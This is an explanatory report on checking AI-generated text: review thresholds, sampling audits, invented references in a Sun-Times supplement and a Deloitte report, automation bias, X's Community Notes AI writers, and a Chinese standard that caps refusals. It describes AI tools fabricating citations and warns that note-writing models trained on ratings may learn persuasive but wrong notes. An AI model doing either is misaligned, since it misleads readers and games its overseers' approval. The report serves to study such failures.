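The last kind can also help an organisation decide who should deal with a text. If the evidence is insufficient, the text can go to an experienced reviewer. If the policy is unclear, someone may need to rewrite it, or the same question will keep arising. The researchers left out evidence from step-by-step reasoning because asking the language models to reason this way made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

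They tested the method with up to nine language models on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, the best simple measure of GPT-4o mini's confidence sent 331 verdicts to a person at a reported cost of $132. The trained predictor sent 148 at a reported cost of $38, or 71% less. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it cut the cost by about 37%. On the videos, the predictor cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 41% but saved nothing for the three models with downloadable weights.

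The formula behind these dollar amounts adds M to the total cost for each mistake that gets through and subtracts M for each one a reviewer catches, so the amounts are not what an organisation would pay. Catching a mistake improves the result by twice the mistake's cost, minus the cost of the review. Under this formula, review appears worthwhile when q is above half of R/M.

The published figures allow an estimate of the total cost of reviews and uncaught mistakes. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a mistake, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave. GPT-4o mini made 150 mistakes in the test. The predictor's 148 reviews caught roughly 100 to 105 of them but cost as much as about 95 mistakes, so it saved the equivalent of only 5 to 10 mistakes compared with trusting every verdict. The simple confidence measure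 did much worse, with 331 reviews that cost as much as about 212 mistakes and caught fewer than 120.

The predictor was clearly better than the simple measure at finding mistakes, but it saved little overall because reviews were expensive relative to mistakes. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake, a person should see a verdict only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistake cost as much as 20 reviews, the same 148 reviews would cost as much as about seven mistakes and still catch at least 100, and reviewing many more verdicts would be worthwhile.

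Bachar and colleagues report that changing the cost ratio does not alter the ranking of the methods, but their figures for other ratios are hard to trust. As the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.64 and then 0.9, GPT-4o mini's cost falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178. This check uses the same decisions at every ratio, so under the formula the cost can only rise steadily.

To use such a predictor, an organisation also needs labelled examples from its own texts and, as with thresholds, a separate value of M for each kind of fault.

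### Estimating misses by sampling

All these decisions depend on knowing how many faulty texts get through, and publishers cannot learn this from the texts sent to reviewers. An audit of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, used a method that any publisher could copy. Ash gives crisis information when a user seems at risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate classifier also monitors what users write, and if it confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with sources of help.

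The auditors took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model judged each conversation four times. In September, psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had missed. This gave the psychologists more work than they could sustain, so in December the auditors required at least three flags out of four.

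Of 800 conversations reviewed in this way, three involved self-harm but had led to no crisis response. This rate of 0.38% applies only to conversations that the judge had flagged. Psychologists would not have seen any conversation that both the judge and the classifier had missed.

So the auditors also drew 600 conversations at random from all 20,000 and gave them to clinicians, who did not know the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in six, and Ash had given crisis information in all six. The sample contained no misses, but the other 19,400 conversations could still contain some.

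A formula known as the rule of three puts a limit on the number. If the true rate of misses is r, a random sample of n conversations contains none with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − r) = log(0.05), which is about −3 with natural logarithms. For small r, log(1 − r) is close to −r, so

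r ≈ 3 / n.

The clinicians found no misses in 600 conversations, so the miss rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. One miss would have raised this limit to about 4.7/600, or 0.8%.

A limit of 0.5% would still allow up to 100 misses in 20,000 conversations. Six of the 600 sampled conversations involved a risk, which suggests about 200 in the whole collection. The sample therefore can't rule out that Ash failed to respond in half of the risky conversations. The auditors report the same uncertainty for the judge, which flagged all six but whose true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. To show that recall was above 95%, they would need about 60 risky conversations without a miss, and they would have to read about 6,000 conversations at random to find that many.

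A publisher can save some of this reading by sampling only drafts that passed its filters. The worked example in the first section ended with 8,716 approved drafts, of which 40 were faulty.

| Approved drafts read, all sound | Upper limit on the share that is faulty | Faulty drafts this allows among 8,716 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 261 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 44 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

With 40 faulty drafts among the 8,716, a random sample of 600 would contain about three on average, and there would be a 6% chance of finding none. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every fault.

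Reading only the approved drafts that scored just below the threshold can miss faults in drafts that scored much lower. GuardChain's misses were mostly prompts with confidently low scores, which a sample taken near the threshold would have overlooked. Faults should still be more common near the threshold, and Ash's auditors used the conversations with only one or two flags in September to look for misses just below the stricter December limit.

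A publisher can sample both groups at different rates and then combine the results. Let N₁ be the number of approved drafts near the threshold and N₂ the number well below it. If readers find m₁ faulty drafts among n₁ from near the threshold, and m₂ among n₂ from well below it, the estimated number of misses is

N₁ × (m₁ / n₁) + N₂ × (m₂ / n₂).

Suppose 716 of the approved drafts are near the threshold and 8,000 are well below it. Readers check 300 drafts from the first group and find six faulty ones, then check 600 from the second and find one. Applying these rates to all the approved drafts gives about 14 missed faulty drafts near the threshold and 13 well below it. The one faulty draft found in the second group adds almost as much to the estimated total as the six found in the first, but the estimate based on it is much less certain.

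The same method works for the rules that the bank's search left out. For each of 120 emails, the system could pick five of the 410 skipped rules at random, and a person could check whether any applied. If none of the 600 sampled rules applied, at most about 0.5% of skipped rules would be relevant. That could still mean two missed rules per email, and an average email in the bank's test had about ten relevant rules. The publisher would therefore need a much larger sample before relying on the search.

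## Errors that human approval let through: a newspaper supplement and a Deloitte report

Sending a doubtful text to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer reads it carefully and recognises the fault. An American newspaper supplement and a report for the Australian government, both published in 2025, contained invented books or articles. A quick search for each title, which takes no special skill, would have raised doubts.

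### A reading list that no editor at the paper saw

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times came with a section called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", which the Philadelphia Inquirer also carried. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the books on its summer reading list did not exist. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, the first entry was "Tidewater Dreams", a made-up novel attributed to a real author, Isabel Allende.

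The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and had not checked the results. He wrote the list for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and ready-made inserts to newspapers. King Features said it had a strict policy against staff and freelancers creating content with AI. But a writer can break such a policy unnoticed if no one checks the text.

The Sun-Times did not check it either. Its owner, Chicago Public Media, admitted this to 404 Media, the news site that traced the section to Hearst (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The owner had never routinely reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. Connecticut Public (2025) notes that a fifth of the paper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. Since the paper had not reviewed these inserts before the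 cuts, staff shortages probably don't explain the missing check.

News outlets reported the fake titles within two days. King Features fired Buscaglia, and Chicago Public Media said it would require its own editors to oversee such content. Its chief executive, Melissa Bell, also said the paper should have told readers that the section came from outside its newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There's Just One Problem*.

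No editor at the Sun-Times looked for AI errors in the supplement, so the case is poor evidence that editors overlook them. The paper had treated the supplier's reputation as proof that someone had checked the text.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

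According to letters the department later released, it had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and later acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use, so the department had no particular reason to distrust the reference list. The department said it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte.

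The report cited two non-existent works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on six pages, and one attributed to Carolyn Adams. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney about conditions on welfare, and cited it to support a point about system design. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, add that the report contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

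An outside reader, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the problems and said he had alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025). On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references. Crawford had already confirmed that the two works were not real.

Deloitte apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. In September, the department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte had assured the Department of Finance that it had done so.

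Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review of the whole report, which would have been more useful before delivery. The corrected version, published in October, omitted more than a dozen of the original references and footnotes and disclosed the agreed use of AI in the technical work. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, and maintained that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

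### Two journal retractions in 2026

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a commentary in the scientific journal PNAS. The commentary's writers had Microsoft Copilot turn the database numbers of their sources into formatted references, which they did not check. Most of the dozen or more references could not be found in public databases, and PNAS retracted the article in July 2026. Formatted references need checking even though formatting looks mechanical, because a language model that completes a reference may generate the author, title and journal itself, and can get any of them wrong.

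The editors of the Journal of Further and Higher Education wrote an opinion piece for the journal that contained several fake references. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it after the editors could not explain how the references got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026). AI may not have been responsible, but when editors write for their own journal, the publisher needs someone else to approve the article.

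### Deferring to the machine

People who do check a text may still trust the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software did not flag. An editor who approves a false date because the automated fact-checker passed the draft makes an error of omission.

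Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check statements they believe come from an AI. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement giving one of the figures "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves to control the errors. They scored the answers to the last seven statements, four of which were wrong.

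Participants caught 82% of the errors with changed digits and about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be recognised only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the statements correctly, compared with the 57% that someone would have scored by marking every statement as wrong.

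Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct statements. This suggests that trust in AI caused some of the misses. But the experiment had no group that saw the same statements without the AI label, so it can't show how many misses were due to automation bias rather than the difficulty of the task.

Half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they called a statement wrong. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct statements, so their overall accuracy was about the same. An approval form could have a similar effect if editors can approve a draft with one click but must explain a rejection in writing. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

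Professional editors may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used online workers or gave experts an unfamiliar task, and the few that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence.

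### Missing what is rare

Even a sceptical reviewer may miss an error if nearly every draft is sound. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

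In the worked example, 40 of the 8,716 approved drafts are faulty. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults would miss four of them, while one who misses 35% would miss 14. A publisher that tests its reviewers on a set in which half the texts are faulty could therefore greatly underestimate how many faults they will miss at work.

*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* describes an experiment on a task a little closer to checking a quotation against its source. The miss rate was 13% when targets were common and 29% when targets made up half of the cases. Forensic science trainees missed about as many as novices did.

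One explanation is that people become more willing to answer "nothing here" when that answer is usually right. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes another, that searchers' minds wander more often when they rarely find anything.

But rarity does not always cause more misses. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without being told whether they were right. They correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. People were therefore worse at recognising the common type, perhaps because a long run of identical answers made them doubt their judgement. An editor who reacted the same way would reject more sound drafts instead of missing more faulty ones.

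Feedback may explain part of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the prevalence effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each decision whether they were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. Editors seldom learn what they missed, so the miss rates from visual search may not apply to them. No experiment described here tested prevalence with AI-written text.

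### Too little time

Evidence on time pressure is weaker. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who took longer missed fewer errors, after the researchers accounted for other differences between them, but also rejected more correct statements. Nobody had a time limit, so the slower participants may have been more careful in general. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people relied more on an initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

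Extra time alone may not help reviewers catch many more errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which forcing people to spend longer on a difficult search did not reduce their misses. Duolingo's reviewers spent about an hour in total on each listening task, but they had specific jobs, such as choosing the best wrong options. An editor given an hour and no instructions might read the same draft twice without opening any of its sources.

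### Planting errors

Airport security systems insert fake weapons into luggage images to monitor screeners and keep them alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68% of the real targets in an ordinary session and 76% when the researchers added images with planted targets. False alarms did not increase significantly.

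In another experiment, with 160 students, some sessions had planted targets of only one kind. In those sessions, students found more real targets of that kind but no more of the other kind. If the same is true of text, a publisher that plants only invented references will make its editors better at finding those but not false quotations. Duolingo, which already mixes training items into its reviewers' work, would need to vary the faults in those items.

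Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double screening, in which two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. The workload was the same because having only one person examine each image left time for the planted ones. In a test with simulated tumours, planted targets led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. People distinguished real targets from false ones about as well as with double screening.

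Researchers measure that ability as

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound texts flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If people flag more of everything, both terms rise and d′ can stay the same. Suppose an editor catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound drafts, which gives a d′ of 2.3. If planted errors make the editor catch 80% without improving d′, the share of sound drafts flagged rises to about 7%. With the 8,716 approved drafts from the worked example, the editor would catch eight more faults but wrongly flag about 450 more drafts. This would be a bad trade at the 20-to-1 cost ratio used earlier if each flag meant a lost draft, but it might be a good one if the editor could settle each doubt in a minute.

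Planting errors in a text can show how many its reviewers miss, as with Duolingo's reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. A publisher that plants only false statements would not learn how often its reviewers overlook missing information, such as a warning that should appear in a health leaflet.

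### Adding a second reviewer

As with automated checks, a second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first one misses. Chen and Howe report that in earlier visual search experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with one study finding that a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another finding no reduction.

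Reviewers with different strengths should be more useful. Together, the AI systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Litvak did not measure false alarms, though, and combining systems would probably have increased them.

In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, the researcher Maxim Topaz described how a second reader caught an error that Topaz had missed. Topaz, who knew that chatbots invent sources, had used one to polish a commentary and had checked every reference. A journal editor still questioned one reference, which the chatbot turned out to have invented and added. The editor may have had an advantage because they had not already read the text many times.

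### Requiring source checks

Topaz later led a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found around 57 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023. Of the papers with invented references, 98.4% had not been corrected or retracted. At that rate, an editor could read well over a hundred papers before finding one invented reference, so it makes sense to have software look up every reference first. Topaz's system, which combined a language model with human checks, was 91% accurate. 李 and 梅 also report that the Science journals use automated tools to check references, and that a spokesperson said the journals had not found any fake ones in their published papers.

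Looking up the references would have caught the works attributed to Crawford, but someone would have had to read Carney's article to find out what it was about.

General instructions to research a text may not be enough to catch its errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People often look for evidence that supports what they have just read, and they can easily mistake an invented article on a real subject for a real article with a similar title.

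A more specific rule would require the editor to open each source and copy the passage that supports the claim. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was much easier than solving the problem themselves. Putting the passage next to the claim should likewise make checking easier. The editor should have to supply these passages for every draft before approving it, because asking for extra work only when something is wrong may discourage people from reporting errors, as it did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

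### Hiding the automated verdict

An editor who hasn't seen the software's flags can't defer to them. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In a pipeline, the editor could record a decision, then see any flags and change the decision if needed. This takes longer because the editor can't go straight to the flagged sentences. A publisher could limit it to a random sample of drafts and compare the errors editors make when they do and don't see the flags first.

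Recchia and colleagues tested a related method with 192 people, who answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The method might be worthwhile for a publisher if missing an error is much worse than rejecting correct text.

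Hiding that AI wrote the text could have the opposite effect to hiding a verdict. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-written, even when the labels were wrong. Telling editors that AI wrote a draft might therefore make them more suspicious of it, even if the draft is sound.

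### Where human review worked

People can remove a large share of errors when they expect them. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and the clinicians often knew what the patient had told them. Omissions were still hard to spot, as they were for the AI systems in Litvak's test.

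Clinicians also seem willing to reject or change AI drafts of messages to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials used relatively few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. This doesn't show how many errors remained. As drafts improve and need fewer edits, clinicians may be more tempted to send them without reading them closely.

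## Community Notes on X: AI writes, automated scores screen, people approve

Community Notes on X correct posts or add context to them, and a note appears publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. AI programs began writing some of the notes in September 2025, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of those shown publicly. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outside researchers can measure how many AI notes the volunteers approve and how long approval takes, although accuracy is much harder to measure.

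### Admission, scores and quotas

When the programme started in 2021, people wrote all the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by researchers who all work on Community Notes, describes how the programme worked in June 2026, after X had opened it to outside developers. An AI writer fetches posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. According to X's developer guide, a note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source. Raters see a label identifying the note as AI-generated.

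A new AI writer must pass three automated checks before raters see any of its notes. The checks cover its 50 most recent drafts:

- At least 95% must have working links.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%.
- On a model called ClaimOpinion, at least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of approved notes, and no more than 30% may score below the level that 95% of approved notes exceed.

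ClaimOpinion is a small language model trained on earlier notes and ratings. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. For example, a link can work but lead to a page that doesn't support the note. Of the 52 accounts that submitted the required 50 drafts, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, perhaps because X lets developers get drafts scored before submitting them.

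After admission, the number of notes a writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate:

(approved − rejected) / (approved + rejected + undecided).

If raters have approved 16 of an AI writer's last 100 notes, rejected 4 and left 80 undecided, the writer's hit rate is 12% and it can submit up to 110 notes a day. The daily limit is 50 notes at a hit rate of 10% and 500 at 20%, but it drops to five or fewer if three of the last five verdicts were rejections. These limits discourage developers from flooding the volunteer raters with weak notes, but they reward approval whether or not the notes are accurate.

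### How the algorithm looks for agreement

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper by X staff and academics, give the formula that predicts the rating of note n by rater u:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

Here μ is the overall mean, and i_u is higher for people who tend to rate notes generously. The factors f_u and f_n stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note term, i_n, is the support that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X shows the note only if i_n passes a threshold.

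The algorithm finds the viewpoint factors that best fit everyone's past ratings, without anyone entering the raters' politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors to right-leaning ones.

Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint factor of +1 and the other 20 have −1. Let μ be 0.2, every i_u be 0 and the threshold be 0.40.

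| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 80 | 72 (90%) | 52 (65%) |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 | 2 (10%) | 13 (65%) |
| All helpful ratings | 74 | 65 |
| Note term, i_n | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the formula must give an average of 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9
0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.30, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.40. For note B, both averages are 0.65, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.45. Note A has more supporters, but the formula attributes much of their support to a shared viewpoint. Even if all 80 people on the larger side had rated note A helpful, its i_n would have reached only 0.35.

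The real algorithm also pulls i_n towards zero, which mostly affects notes with few ratings. If the penalty is λ × i_n² and the other terms stay fixed, the best fit for a note with k ratings is

i_n = m × k / (k + λ),

where m is the average rating left over after subtracting the other terms. With λ set at 5 for illustration, note B would score 0.30 after 10 ratings and 0.43 after 100. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings for approval but only five for rejection.

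Li and colleagues also set out the division of labour X adopted, in which people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. They argue that public trust depends on who evaluates a note rather than who writes it. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X who works on Community Notes, gave a more practical reason: if AI could both write and rate notes, X might fill up with false fact-checks, according to TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*.

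### X's own AI writer

The most productive AI writer is the Community Writer, which X runs through several accounts. One model first selects the flagged posts where a note is most likely to be approved. Two versions of Grok then research each post and write up to three drafts apiece, unless they find that the post needs no note or that good sources are lacking. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.

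Other models then check the chosen drafts for reasons to reject them. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent approved notes and 100 recent ones that failed. If the post contains an image or video, a third compares screenshots of the post and the sources. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

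In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. The automated stages discarded about five in six, and it submitted the remaining 40,000 or so. Raters approved about 3,600 of those, or about one in eleven.

Some of the false rejections can be measured. In the largest feed of flagged posts, the first model discarded 83% of posts before they reached Grok. The full feed included 73.4% of the posts on which raters approved a human-written note, but the posts that remained after this selection included only 55.8%. The model had removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that raters thought deserved a note. The same calculation isn't possible for the 200,000 discarded drafts because no rater saw them, but X could submit a small random sample to estimate how many would have passed.

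In May 2026, the news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes that month. X itself later turned out to run most of the successful ones. In *Briefing*, DiResta (2026) found that six X accounts wrote over 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all approved notes. DiResta argues that X has regained much of the power it had given its users.

X's engineers reply that the Community Writer faces the same admission checks, quotas and raters as any other AI writer, and they have published its code. But outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to X's data, both of which X's engineers can use for free, and few could afford to discard 200,000 drafts a month. People still decide which notes appear, but X now writes many of the notes they rate.

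Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted notes for X that contributors improve through ratings and written suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. Miller and colleagues exclude these collaborative notes from their figures.

### Approval rates of AI and human notes

Two studies got opposite results on whether raters approve more AI notes than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the R Street Institute think tank, compared all the notes written over seven months. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

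| Study | Period | AI notes approved | Human notes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Purnell's comparison probably favours AI, because people can write about any post, however obscure, while AI writers get only posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's comparison favours people, who didn't have to wait for a flag. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings.

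To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. When people rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. When they preferred one, they chose the AI note 54% of the time. Raters therefore seem to like AI notes about as much as human ones, or slightly more, a much smaller advantage than in Purnell's figures. The advantage was largest among raters with moderate viewpoints.

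Approval rates have since fallen, at least for X's own accounts. DiResta puts their rate at about 9% when deleted notes are included. The Community Writer deletes many failing notes before they receive a verdict, so leaving those out would overstate its approval rate.

The complaint that most set AI notes apart from human ones was that the post didn't need a note. In Li and Bakker's test, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes on the same posts. The AI writer sometimes took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. Fact-checking the note would not catch this error, since every claim in an unnecessary note can be true.

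### Notes that never get a verdict

About 88% of all notes remain undecided, according to DiResta. The share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI writers did not create the problem. Purnell suggests that directing raters to notes by the most successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections that users see.

More ratings would settle only some of these notes. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, but the other 46% already had enough to be eligible for approval. A note also stays undecided if its early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most are favourable.

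DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Posts claimed that officials had rigged the count against candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and people and AI writers submitted corrections. Raters approved none of them. The algorithm is designed to withhold notes that lack support from both sides, but withholding a correction backed by good evidence is still a false rejection.

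X mainly replies that AI makes better use of the volunteers' time. The Community Writer produced 52% of approved notes in June but received only 22% of all ratings. Across all AI writers, Purnell counted 304 ratings for each approved note, compared with 908 for human writers. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes approved each day rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined.

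Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a large number of AI notes could overwhelm raters and discourage human writers. During Purnell's study, human writers submitted between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, with no clear sign that AI was displacing them. But AI wrote only 7.4% of notes in that period, a far smaller share than now. These totals also don't show whether individual raters become less careful as they read more notes.

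### What a delay costs

In Purnell's study, half of the AI notes that received a verdict received it within 6.0 hours of submission, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes. The slowest tenth of each took about 45 hours or more. The post has usually been circulating for some time before a note is submitted. Even in X's largest and fastest feed, the median post was about three hours old when it became available to AI writers.

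Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Suppose a false post gets 80% of its reposts before its note appears. If the note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the total. A note that appeared after 40% of the reposts would prevent about 28%.

Faster writing helps a little, but a note still has to wait for ratings. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted. *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X was also preparing to notify people when a post they had liked, replied to or reposted received a note. *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026) pointed out that X already appeared to do this. An alert may correct someone's belief,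 but it comes after that person has helped to spread the post.

### Agreement and accuracy

The best-known accuracy figure for Community Notes is from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers, and good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so the figure may not apply to AI notes on breaking news or elections.

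CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes several wrong AI notes but gives no overall error rate. Two were based on the assumption that Donald Trump was no longer president, and raters approved neither. Another wrongly claimed that a video of an October 2025 No Kings protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters didn't approve it either, but screenshots of the draft spread and became the basis for a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz. A publisher can avoid this kind of failure by keeping unapproved drafts private, but X has to show them to many volunteers.

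The ratings are only indirect evidence of accuracy. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who disliked a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether AI or a human wrote it. The AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale of factual reporting, compared with 3.2 for human notes. But many of the cited sites were not rated on that scale, and a note can misrepresent even an excellent source.

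The approval formula doesn't measure truth. If both sides share a mistaken belief, a false note that repeats it can get a high score. Li and colleagues warned that language models trained to earn helpful ratings might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes. That risk has grown because X now uses past ratings to train one of the Community Writer's two writing models and several of the models that select posts and reject drafts. An error that raters tend to overlook could therefore pass every stage. Automation bias could make this worse if raters trust an AI note because it looks well researched.

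There is little evidence that smooth writing alone gets a note approved. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer and harder to read than the human notes, but raters praised them more often for good sources and neutral language. Those are good reasons to trust a note, but a wrong note can also cite reputable sources and use neutral language.

Requiring agreement protects against a common kind of error, false notes that help one political side. Such a note also has to win over raters on the other side, who have a motive to open its sources and look for mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it. This might expose a misused source, but raters would then have to assess two additional fluent AI arguments.

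Independent specialists could measure accuracy directly by checking every claim in a random sample of approved AI notes, without knowing who wrote each note. If 97% of notes were accurate, a sample of 300 would contain about nine faulty ones and would estimate the true rate to within about two percentage points. Adding human notes to the sample would show whether AI had made notes more accurate as well as more numerous.

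## China's national standard: required filters and a limit on refusals

Most of the organisations described so far decide how strict their own checks are. In China, a national standard sets minimum sizes for AI services' keyword lists and test sets, and minimum pass rates for the text their models write. Unusually, it limits both how much unacceptable text a model may produce and how many acceptable questions it may refuse.

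The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard mainly tests the model with sample questions, whereas a publisher's pipeline checks every draft. A model that passes can then answer users without a person reading each reply.

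### A recommended standard and a compulsory filing

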